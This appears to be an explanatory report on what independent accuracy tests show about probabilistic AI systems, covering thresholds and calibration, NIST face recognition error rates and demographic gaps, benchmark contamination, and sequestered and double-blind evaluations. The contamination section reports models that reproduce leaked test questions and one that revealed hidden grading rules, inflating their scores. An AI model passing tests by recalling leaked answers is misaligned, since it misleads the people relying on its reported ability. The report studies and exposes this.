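# What Independent Accuracy Tests Can and Cannot Establish About Probabilistic AI Systems

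## What accuracy testing means for a probabilistic system

Accuracy testing means running an artificial intelligence (AI) system on cases whose correct answers the tester already has, and counting how often the system gets them right. Governments, companies and researchers test face recognition software, medical image readers, weather models and chatbots in this way. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Department of Commerce, does much of the public testing in the United States. The public often sees the result as a single number, such as "92% accurate".

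An accuracy figure for a pocket calculator would need little explanation, because the same sum always gives the same answer. Many AI systems are probabilistic, meaning they output a score or a probability, or can answer the same question differently on different occasions. A figure of 92% can therefore describe systems that behave quite differently in use, so a reader has to know how the tester arrived at it.

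### The parts of a test

Suppose a city housing office wants software that sorts incoming emails into complaints and everything else. A tester collects 200 old emails. Two clerks read them all and agree that 50 are complaints and 150 are not. The tester then runs the software on the 200 emails, finds that its output matches the clerks' verdict on 184 of them, and reports an accuracy of 92%.

The system is one version of the email software with one set of settings. The 200 emails are the test cases. The clerks' verdicts are the answer key, which researchers also call the ground truth. The metric is the rule that turns matches and mismatches into a number. Here it is the share of emails sorted correctly, and the reported figure is 92%.

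Changing any of these parts can change the figure. Emails from a single cold January would contain many heating complaints and few noise complaints. If the clerks misread an email, the software loses a point for sorting it correctly. The metric matters too, because a program that labeled every email "not a complaint" would score 75% on this test without finding one complaint.

Even the boundaries of the system can be unclear. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions such as browsing the web or editing files. It depends on surrounding software, called scaffolding, for its tools and instructions, and the same model can perform better or worse with different scaffolding. The Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) lists scaffolding design among the additional problems that evaluators of agents face.

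A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and many published figures about language models come from benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced draft guidance in January 2026, recommends benchmarks particularly to organizations short of time, expertise or money, but says they cannot meet every goal an evaluator might have.

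### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

Many systems output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold that turns it into a decision. Suppose the email software gives each message a number between 0 and 1, higher for messages that look more like complaints, and the office treats any message above the threshold as a complaint. With the threshold at 0.5, the software misses 6 of the 50 complaints and wrongly flags 10 of the other 150 emails, which makes 16 errors and an accuracy of 92%. At 0.8, it misses 14 complaints and wrongly flags 2 other emails. The accuracy is still 92%, but more than twice as many people with a complaint get no reply. The tester therefore has to ask which threshold produced the figure and how many errors of each kind the software made.

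Face recognition software compares two photos and outputs a similarity score. NIST separately counts false matches, where the software matches photos of two different people, and false non-matches, where it fails to match two photos of the same person. GCN (2018), a magazine on government technology, reported that Patrick Grother, the computer scientist who ran NIST's face recognition tests, held that accuracy in this field cannot be given as a single percentage. Testers instead plot the false match rate against the false non-match rate. A score need not be a probability. A classifier that looks for complaints ranks an email scored 0.8 above one scored 0.7, but this doesn't guarantee that 80% of the emails scored 0.8 are complaints.

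Other systems are probabilistic because they sample their output. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, produces text piece by piece, and usually draws each piece at random from a weighted list of candidates. If the housing office uses such a model, it may label the same email a complaint on Monday and something else on Tuesday. One run of the test therefore gives one of many possible results, so the tester has to decide how many runs to make and measure how much the results differ.

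An average over those runs still doesn't show whether a model's errors are predictable. Imagine two models that each sort 184 of the 200 emails correctly on every run. One fails every time on the same 16 emails, all written in Spanish, so the office can send Spanish emails to a clerk instead. The other fails on a different 16 each time, and no such rule will help. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says that standard accuracy metrics cannot separate these two patterns in AI agents, although only predictable failures allow a targeted remedy. The second model lacks consistency, which is the degree to which a system gives the same result when someone repeats the same task.

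Some systems state a probability outright, as weather forecasters do for rain. If the email software reports an 80% chance that a message is a complaint, a tester can check that number by gathering all the emails that received about 80% and counting the complaints. One email isn't enough, because an 80% chance allows for either outcome. If there are 40 such emails, about 32 should be complaints. If only 24 are, the software was overconfident. An accuracy figure doesn't reveal this overconfidence, because once the tester has rounded each probability to a yes or a no, a wrong answer given at 99% counts the same as one given at 55%.

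Mistakes in the answer key can distort these checks. If a system gives a correct answer with high confidence but the key is wrong, the system will look overconfident. The Princeton University researchers found this problem in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. When they kept only tasks they had verified, leaving out those with known grading errors, almost every agent scored better on how well its confidence predicted its success.

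A single product can be probabilistic in all of these ways. An office might use a language model to sort each email and output a confidence score, and act only on answers that score above 90%. The model samples its answer, the score is a probability that a tester can check, and the office applies a threshold of 90%.

### Accuracy, reliability, calibration and external validity

These words overlap in everyday speech, and even more in product brochures. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, takes several of its definitions from ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (TS 5723, 2022), a vocabulary from two international standards organizations.

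Accuracy is the share of test cases on which the tester judges the system's output correct. The ISO/IEC definition is broader and covers how close any result is to the true value or to a value "accepted as being true". The answers in an answer key fit the latter description.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) quotes the ISO/IEC definition of reliability as the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", over a given time and under given conditions. Because a claim of reliability must cover a stated period and set of conditions, an accuracy test that lasts one afternoon cannot establish it.

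A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. It can be accurate but poorly calibrated, for example if it states 60% confidence in answers that are right 92% of the time.

External validity is the degree to which a test result holds in actual use. The email software may reach 92% on last year's messages but fall well below that once the office opens an online form and people start writing differently.

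Some statisticians use "reliability" to mean calibration, which can be confused with the engineering sense that NIST adopted. The Princeton University researchers start from the engineering sense and divide reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning how much harm failures cause. Calibration is one of their measures of predictability, so under their definition a well-calibrated system may still lack consistency, robustness, or safety.

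NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other qualities of a trustworthy system. It advises testers to pair every accuracy measurement with a clearly defined, realistic test set that represents the expected conditions of use, and to document the method. It also distinguishes measurement from validation, which requires objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. The housing office's 92% is a measurement, and it becomes part of a validation only once the office has decided what it needs the software to do and how many missed complaints it can tolerate.

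### What NIST does

NIST's work in this area began in the late 1960s with automated fingerprint identification. According to NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation*, the agency has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems, mostly for accuracy and robustness. In its face recognition program, developers submit finished software. NIST does not train the algorithms, and its rules forbid the software to adapt to the images it receives during the test.

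NIST publishes what it measures and sets no pass mark. Its *Artificial intelligence* describes the agency's mission as nonregulatory and its guidance as voluntary for companies, and other bodies issue certificates. NIST also has a technical reason not to set a pass mark. In a draft on AI measurement, it said that no single metric or method could meaningfully measure all of AI, and that it could not itself examine every application and setting. An error rate that is tolerable for unlocking a phone may be far too high for a police search. The Risk Management Framework therefore leaves people to judge which metrics to use and what value is good enough.

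Two parts of NIST do most of this work. One is the Information Technology Laboratory, a long-standing research laboratory with a broad remit that includes developing ways to measure how trustworthy AI systems are and contributing to technical standards. Its current programs include evaluations of generated text, images, video and code, and Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, a project that provides resources for organizations evaluating their own systems.

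The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is newer and has a narrower scope. The Commerce Department created it in June 2025 out of the former US AI Safety Institute. CAISI evaluates frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Slides that NIST (2026) presented to an advisory committee in March describe tests of software engineering, mathematics and general reasoning, as well as tests for dangerous abilities in cyberattack, chemistry and biology. CAISI also assesses Chinese models and measures how easily attackers can hijack AI agents. NIST staff from both units together wrote a 2026 report on the statistics of language model benchmarks.

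*Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order of September 29, instructs US agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI". Newer NIST pages therefore use that term, but this report uses "AI". CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its older name appears on most of the work discussed below. In December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the Risk Management Framework, titled SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. The definitions of accuracy and reliability above come from version 1.0.

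CAISI's position is less settled than the laboratory's. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November, described a center with a $10 million annual budget and no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. Two former government officials said anonymously that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which some critics fear could lead to altered or muted findings. NIST still lists a draft guide to testing from the center, open for comment until February 2027, but outsiders cannot examine test results that the center does not publish.

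### Who runs the test

NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks addresses developers, the organizations that deploy AI, and third-party evaluators. All of them may run the same benchmark, but with different knowledge and interests.

Developers can test every version of a system, and they are best placed to check whether the test questions were in its training data. They also choose which results to publish. A developer who repeatedly adjusts a system while watching its score on one set of cases may, without intending to mislead, get a score that overstates the system's accuracy.

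A buyer has its own cases, which no developer can supply. The housing office has its tenants' emails and a fair idea of how much harm a missed complaint does. It probably lacks a statistician, and it may have only a few hundred labeled examples. NIST has begun to help such organizations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft from the summer of 2026 that sets out a four-stage method for organizations to build evaluations around their own objectives. CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, to support the evaluation of AI at the point of purchase.

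Third parties such as NIST have no product to sell and can run competing products on identical cases, which makes their figures useful for comparison. Their independence is limited, however, when the system under test runs on the developer's computers. The March slides from NIST list agreements that give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release, permission to probe them in ways the terms of service would otherwise forbid, and an arrangement to share results confidentially. A tester working on these terms may learn much that is never made public. A third party also cannot choose cases to suit every buyer, so a housing office that reads an independent report of 92% accuracy still has to find out whose emails were in the test.

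## Error rates and thresholds in NIST's face recognition tests

NIST tests face recognition software in its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) and publishes each algorithm's error rates with the type of photograph and the threshold used. The program was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test until 2023, when NIST moved related tasks, such as estimating age or judging photo quality, into a separate program.

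### How NIST runs the test

A developer sends NIST a compiled program, which NIST can run without seeing the source code. Each developer may make one submission every four months in the main categories, according to *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a program page that NIST still updates. NIST runs the program on photographs that developers never see, which come from visa applications, police bookings and border crossings. In a June talk, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) describes the tests as free, repeatable and "black box".

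The program finds the face in each photo and converts it into a list of numbers called a template. It then compares two templates and returns a similarity score. Each developer chooses its own scale, so a score means little by itself. Grother ran several algorithms on two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm gave the pair 0.4118, which was a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high. A 2014 algorithm gave the pair a higher score, 0.562, but failed to match the photos, because about one in 500 pairs of different people would score that high with that algorithm.

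With a threshold in place, NIST can express false non-matches and false matches as rates:

- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs that score below the threshold.
- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs that score at or above the threshold.

The false match rate depends on which different-person pairs are tested. Software can easily tell a young man from an old woman, so a test full of such pairs would produce a misleadingly low rate. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides last updated in December 2025, says that the two people in a pair should be of similar age, sex and ethnicity. The main one-to-one tests exclude pairs of different sexes but otherwise mix people more freely.

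To compare algorithms fairly, NIST holds the false match rate constant and sets a separate threshold for each algorithm. Suppose the target is one false match in a million comparisons. NIST finds the score that only one in a million different-person pairs reaches, uses it as the algorithm's threshold, and reports the false non-match rate at that threshold.

### Why "99.9% accurate" is not enough

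In a hypothetical test with 1,000 same-person pairs and 1,000,000 different-person pairs, an algorithm with its threshold at 0.6 misses 2 same-person pairs (a false non-match rate of 0.2%) and wrongly matches 1,000 different-person pairs (a false match rate of 0.1%). With the threshold at 0.8, it misses 10 same-person pairs (1%) and wrongly matches only 1 different-person pair (0.0001%). Moving the threshold can't reduce both errors at once, so lowering both takes a better algorithm or better photographs.

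A buyer needs to know both error rates at the same threshold, together called the operating point, because useless software can score well on a single accuracy figure. At the lower threshold, the algorithm makes 1,002 errors in 1,001,000 comparisons, so a seller could call it 99.9% accurate. A program that never declared a match would make 1,000 errors, which is also 99.9% accuracy. The seller might instead mean that the software recognizes 99.9% of same-person pairs, but software that declared every pair a match would recognize 100%.

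An agency's choice of threshold can depend as much on staffing as on security. An agency with three reviewers may set the threshold according to how many possible matches they can check in a day.

### Verification and search

One-to-one verification checks whether two photos show the same person, as when a passport gate compares a traveler with the photo in the passport. One-to-many search looks for a person in a database of enrolled photos, called a gallery. Search is harder because the software has to give a low score to every wrong person in the gallery.

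NIST uses different error rates for searches. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone at or above the threshold. The false negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate, is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person. Both rates are calculated per search, and one search may involve millions of comparisons.

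A search can also run without a threshold. In what NIST calls investigation mode, the software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps eight, however weak their scores. Every search for an absent person then produces false candidates, so the false positive identification rate is 100% and somebody has to check the list. But this mode can return correct matches that a threshold would exclude. In a report on searches, NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones. In identification mode, the software returns only candidates above a threshold, which suits uses such as aircraft boarding, where staff seldom intervene. Miss rates measured in the two modes can't be compared with each other.

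### Gallery size and rare targets

Even a very low false match rate can produce frequent false matches when the gallery is large. Suppose the rate is one in a million, the gallery holds a million people, and the person in the search photo is not among them. Each comparison has a 0.999999 chance of correctly finding no match. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that all of them do so is 0.999999 to the millionth power, or about 37%. The search therefore returns at least one false match about 63% of the time.

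NIST writes the general formula as FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where N is the number of people in the gallery. When the false match rate (FMR) is far below 1/N, FMR × N gives nearly the same answer. Reducing the 63% to about 1% for this gallery would require a false match rate of one in 100 million.

The formula doesn't fit every product. NIST says most search algorithms compare the new photo with each gallery photo in turn, but a significant minority do not. Some adjust each score based on the other scores from the gallery. Others index the gallery and skip most of the comparisons, and their false positive rate may hardly grow with the gallery. NIST therefore tests searches directly instead of relying on predictions from one-to-one results.

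The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist. Suppose 10,000 people pass a camera and 5 of them are on the list. The system detects 90% of those 5, or 4.5 people on average. It also raises false alerts for 0.1% of the other 9,995, or about 10 people. About 4.5 of the 14.5 alerts, or 31%, are correct. If 500 of the 10,000 were on the list, the same error rates would give about 450 correct alerts and fewer than 10 false ones, so 98% would be correct.

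NIST's slides contrast boarding gates, where nearly everyone belongs on the flight, with stadiums, where almost no one is on the watchlist. An accuracy test can measure the detection rate and the false alarm rate, but whoever installs the camera has to estimate how many people on the watchlist will walk past it.

### Leading results in 2025 and 2026

Neurotechnology, a company that takes part in the tests, reproduces figures from NIST's one-to-one table as of October 19, 2026, on its page *FRTE 1:1 Verification*. The table lists one algorithm from each of 451 developers.

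| Photographs compared | False match rate | Lowest false non-match rate | Median false non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa with border, head angles at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
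| Border photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo with kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The best algorithm for visa and border photos fails to match about one same-person pair in 700. With kiosk photos, the best result is one failure in 30, even though the kiosk test allows ten times as many false matches, which lowers the failure rate. Visa photos are mostly well-lit portraits, and an officer takes the border photos with a webcam. Nobody supervises the kiosk, so many people look down at the camera, some faces are partly outside the frame, and other people appear in the background.

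Poor photographs also widen the gap between algorithms. On mugshots, the median algorithm misses about twice as many pairs as the best one, but when the head angles differ by 45 degrees or more, it misses 16 times as many.

Grother calls the range of conditions in which face recognition should work its "capture envelope", which includes lighting, blur, resolution, expression and the angle of the head. The best algorithms can cope with photos well outside the usual limits. In one demonstration, recent algorithms were given a 2014 photo of Grother with his head turned 90 degrees and found his 2004 portrait in a gallery of 12 million other people. But when Grother compared faces from images of 32 by 24 pixels, different people received high similarity scores, so a threshold chosen on good portraits may let through many more false matches than its owner expects.

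Age also affects error rates, especially for people first photographed as children. In a test Grother reported, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI searched a gallery of 1.6 million people for those first photographed in their early teens. When the new photos were taken ten years after the first, the algorithm missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men.

Published error rates are very low for searches on good photos. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*, a trade press article on NIST's March 2025 results, reports that the Japanese company NEC had the lowest error rate on a gallery of 12 million mugshots, at 0.07%. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N* explains that NIST's search leaderboard normally sets the threshold so that 3 in 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery return a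 false match.

A more recent announcement is harder to use because it gives no error rates. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, said in August that it now ranked first on the 12-million mugshot gallery and in searches that match visa and border photos. It also said it had cut its errors on the visa and border test by more than 40% since its 2025 submission, but a 40% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 6% or from 0.10% to 0.06%.

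### Differences between demographic groups

In December 2019, NIST published a study of whether face recognition errors vary with a person's sex, age, and race or country of birth. It reported false positives and false negatives separately, for both verification and search. In one part, NIST compared every photo in a set of about 442,000 with every photo in another set of almost the same size, making 195 billion comparisons. For each algorithm, it used a single threshold that had given a false match rate of 3 in 100,000 on mugshots. A working system usually has one threshold for everyone because it can't adjust the threshold to the person in the photo.

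NIST announced as its main result that false positive rates differed between groups much more than false negative rates did, across many but not all algorithms. A later NIST summary lists higher false match rates for women and for people from East Asia and Africa, even with cooperative subjects. Some Chinese algorithms made more false matches among Europeans. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (infoDOCKET, 2019), which reprints the NIST press release, reports that algorithms developed in Asia showed no dramatic gap between Asian and white faces in one-to-one tests. Grother called this an encouraging sign that more diverse training data might help, but the study had not investigated causes. The team also found higher false positive rates for African American women in one-to-many searches.

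The two kinds of error have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says that false negatives depend heavily on image quality. For example, poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall people at an angle. False matches occur even in excellent photos, when an algorithm gives higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another. This can happen when the training data includes too few people from a group. Better cameras may therefore reduce false negatives without closing the gap in false matches between groups. When critics called its test photos too ideal, NIST accepted that it doesn't have photos with every possible defect, but pointed out that large differences in false matches appear even in good portraits.

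NIST's December 2025 slides show that false match rates can still differ widely between demographic groups. One algorithm had a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000, or about 1 in 33,000. When NIST compared people of the same sex, age group and country of birth, the rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35. It was 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65.

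The slides also describe a search test on a gallery of about 350,000 people from four regions of birth. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that 2 in 1,000 searches for East European women absent from the gallery returned a false match. For one algorithm, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, or roughly 40% of searches. For another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

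Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women. More people from a group means more chances of a false match within that group. Dividing each rate by the number of women from that group, an approximation NIST uses, leaves a roughly 60-fold gap.

A group can also be a minority in the gallery and still suffer most of the false alarms. NIST gives a hypothetical example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men. If operators search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are absent from the gallery, they can expect about 200 false alarms for the women and 8 for the men. NIST advises owners to set the threshold for whichever group has the highest false positive rate. This protects that group but raises the miss rate for everyone.

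### Rankings, progress and known image types

The design suits ranking products because every algorithm processes the same hidden photos under the same limit on false matches. But each ranking applies only to one type of photo and one such limit, and different companies often lead in different categories. Small leads may not matter to a buyer. On mugshots, Neurotechnology's algorithm missed 0.22% of same-person pairs and the best algorithm missed 0.20%, a difference of 2 pairs in 10,000. Moving from border photos to kiosk photos raises the miss rate of even the best algorithms by far more than that.

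The tests also show progress, most clearly over long periods. Grother gives the example of two algorithms from 2014 that failed on photos of John Lennon, and warns buyers about the risk of running old versions. Recent gains in one-to-one tests on good photos are much smaller. Between March 2023 and October 2026, the lowest false non-match rate fell from 0.16% to 0.14% for visa and border photos and from 0.21% to 0.20% for mugshots. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that the leader in February 2023 had 99.88% correct matches on galleries of 12 million mugshots, an error rate of 0.12%. NEC's error rate two years later was 0.07%.

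Changes to the test data can be mistaken for changes in the software. In 2019, NIST replaced its mugshot collection with one that had more reliable identity labels, which substantially lowered measured false non-match rates (NIST, 2019). The agency also paused testing in August 2025, partly to bring in new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. Differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point across that pause are therefore weak evidence of progress. Some apparent errors may also remain in the data. In the 12-million mugshot test, Grother attributes some high scores between supposedly different people to twins and siblings, and others to one person enrolled under two identities.

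The tests give precise error rates for known types of image. An airport with supervised webcams can learn a good deal from the border results, but the kiosk results are more relevant to one planning unattended kiosks. False alarm rates in searches transfer less easily because they depend on who is in the gallery being searched, and NIST warns that the results in its demographic search table do not generalize to other galleries. It recommends that owners test the systems they operate, including by running large batches of searches offline. NIST's algorithm tests also leave out the cameras, staff and procedures that police and border agencies add.

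## Hidden test data, answer keys and graders

NIST's face recognition tests rely on photographs that developers never see. For most language model benchmarks, researchers publish the questions, often with the answers, so that anyone can run the test. Developers train language models on text from across the web, which can include the published questions, a problem called contamination. Contamination, errors in the answer key and poor grading can all distort a score before any statistical analysis.

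### How contamination inflates scores

A contaminated model can recall answers that it could not have worked out. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of question, and its training data included a quarter of the benchmark's questions with their answers. If it recalls all of those answers and solves 60% of the rest, it scores 70%, but it would still solve only 60% of new questions of the same kind.

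*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models it covered. The paper also cites research showing that leaks inflate test scores more when more material has leaked and when the model is larger.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bugs from open-source projects. The original fixes are online, so models may have seen them in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 prompted three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting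 scores on the benchmark.

### Looking for leaked questions

Outsiders rarely have access to the training data, so they look for indirect signs that it included the test. A model may predict the test's text unusually well, complete a question when given half of it, or score lower on newly written questions of the same kind. Each sign has other possible explanations. For instance, ordinary wording is easy to predict, and the new questions may be harder.

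*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a stricter test of four Chinese base models, which are language models that have had only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with the reference answer, when none of it was in the input. After solving one problem from HumanEval, a programming benchmark, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four in order and reproduced a typo, "examble".

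| Base model | Share of HumanEval leaked | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last when its leaked answers earn no credit. The leaks extended well beyond programming. ERNIE wrote out 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA, while DeepSeek's model wrote out none. For the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, the figures were 80.1% for ERNIE and 0.8% for DeepSeek's model.

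The adjusted scores don't estimate how well a model would do without the leak. ERNIE solved every HumanEval problem, including the few that did not leak, so its adjusted score of 3.66% was the highest possible. On GSM8K, it answered about 86% of the unleaked questions correctly, compared with 91% overall. Either it can solve many GSM8K problems unaided, or those questions leaked too and the strict matching rule missed them.

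Leaks can also occur later, when developers train a model to carry out tasks. One task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. When the same researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to list its instructions, it listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checks, although the task never mentions them. During normal work, the model's output included apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

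A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark without training on its questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate on 89 programming tasks fell from 83.8% to 68.0% after small changes to the requirements or starting code. The drop suggests that the model had adapted to the original versions, although the changes may also have made some tasks harder.

Anyone who can send questions to a model can run a simpler check. *CleanScore* (2026) compares accuracy on a question's public wording with accuracy on independently written versions that need the same answer and reasoning. A gap suggests that the model memorized the wording. But a model that memorized the answer may do well on every version, so the lack of a gap is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the question.

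*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that even recent questions do not guarantee an uncontaminated test, and that inflated scores do not necessarily change the order of a leaderboard. If every model gains equally, only the scores are misleading, but the four base models did not gain equally.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

The most direct defense is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary program that tests models on sequestered data, which the tester keeps hidden from developers. Its first tests are for vision language models, which take in images as well as text.

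Organizations can take part as data providers or model providers. A data provider gives NIST an original dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, then learns how well leading models do that task. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not classified.

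NIST posts the results of every submitted system and names the organization that submitted it. Hidden questions alone would not stop a developer from testing many versions and publishing only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a leading AI company that tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the top scorer.

The program's road map, which NIST (2026) issued on July 24, has four phases:

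1. In the current phase, NIST accepts very few new tests and models while it works out its procedures with outside partners.
2. It then accepts a small number of each and widens the range of tasks and evaluation methods.
3. Next, it accepts large numbers of tests and models.
4. Finally, it keeps expanding and adapts the program to new needs.

NIST has set no dates for these phases, which depend on its capacity and on how many organizations take part. It wants the program to eventually be fully automated, with hundreds of tests.

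The first three tests use different metrics. NIST's *Quantum Dot Control* (2026) concerns tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons and could be used in quantum computers. The model receives part of a diagram of a device's electrical response and gives the probabilities that this part shows no dot, one dot or two. Suppose the answer key gives one dot a probability of 1, and the model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.04, with a mean of about 0.047. NIST averages these means over 641 images.

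In NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026), the model receives an image of DNA sequencing data and a list of variants, which are places where a person's DNA differs from a reference genome. It must classify the whole list as correct or incorrect. The metric averages the share of faulty lists the model accepts and the share of correct lists it rejects.

The public safety test shows the model three frames from a video and asks whether they contain evidence of a public safety event. NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026) scores the answers with a detection cost function, which weights each kind of error by its cost and by how often events are expected to occur:

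Cost = (cost of a miss × event rate × miss rate) + (cost of a false alarm × (1 − event rate) × false alarm rate)

The miss rate is the share of real events that the model fails to report, and the false alarm rate is the share of non-events that it reports as events. NIST sets the cost of a miss at 1 and that of a false alarm at 20, and assumes that events make up 1% of cases, whatever their share of the test. It then divides the result by the lowest cost a system could achieve without looking at the images. With these values, that system would always answer "no", at a cost of 0.01. The formula becomes:

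Score = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

The factor of 1,980 is 20 × 0.99 ÷ 0.01. It is so large because the scoring weights false alarms more heavily than misses, and non-events are far more common than events. NIST describes the harm of a false alarm as a dispatcher reviewing images unnecessarily. A city more worried about missing a fire would need different weights, and might then prefer a different model.

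By mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed scores for only one system, "Example Model 1", which NIST's *AITE Overview* describes as an open-source model released in fall 2025. The table gives its scores with 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance in the selection of test cases. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

| Test | Trials | Metric | Example Model 1 | Score without looking at the images |
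|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) | At most 0.22 |
| Genome variant curation | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.561 (0.549 to 0.572) | 0.50 |
| Public safety events | 3,000 | Detection cost function | 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) | 1.00 |

On the first two tests, the model did worse than uninformed guessing. Giving each quantum dot state a probability of one third would produce an error of at most 0.22, and tossing a coin on the genome test would produce an average error rate of 0.50.

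The model did much better on the public safety test. If NIST used its published formula, the model raised no false alarms, because even one false alarm in 3,000 trials would have added at least 0.66 to its score. It would then have missed about 7% of events. NIST lists only the combined score, so readers can't confirm either rate.

### Hiding the model as well as the questions

AITE requires a developer to submit its model to NIST. Many companies refuse to give outsiders their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because the weights are valuable and could be misused. An evaluator can instead send questions to the company's servers, but then the company could see the questions.

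*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August a pilot in which Google DeepMind tried a way around this problem. The evaluator could not see the weights of the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and Google could not see the questions. The weights and questions both went into a secure enclave, a protected computing environment whose chips encrypt data in memory so that even the cloud company running the machine should be unable to read it.

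Before sending anything, each side checks a signed digital fingerprint of the software in the enclave. They then review each other's code. Either side can redact secret parts of its code, but those parts may use only approved functions that cannot send data out. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they agreed on.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested the model on dangerous requests that no model had ever processed. The requests came from a reserve set belonging to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about harmful content. The organizations had used only public material in a 2024 trial, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by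 OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software.

The pilot still required some trust in Google. AVERI agreed to go ahead even though it could not inspect all of Google's code, because replacing the proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering work. The evaluators also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude, but here Google was the cloud company and also owned the model, Gemini. Trask and colleagues reported no test scores, so the pilot is evidence only about the procedure.

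### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The conflict disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights, because evaluators can then run the model on computers they control. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in April 2026, using nine benchmarks. Two were not public: PortBench, CAISI's own test of translating software between programming languages, and a set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that a few third parties may have seen.

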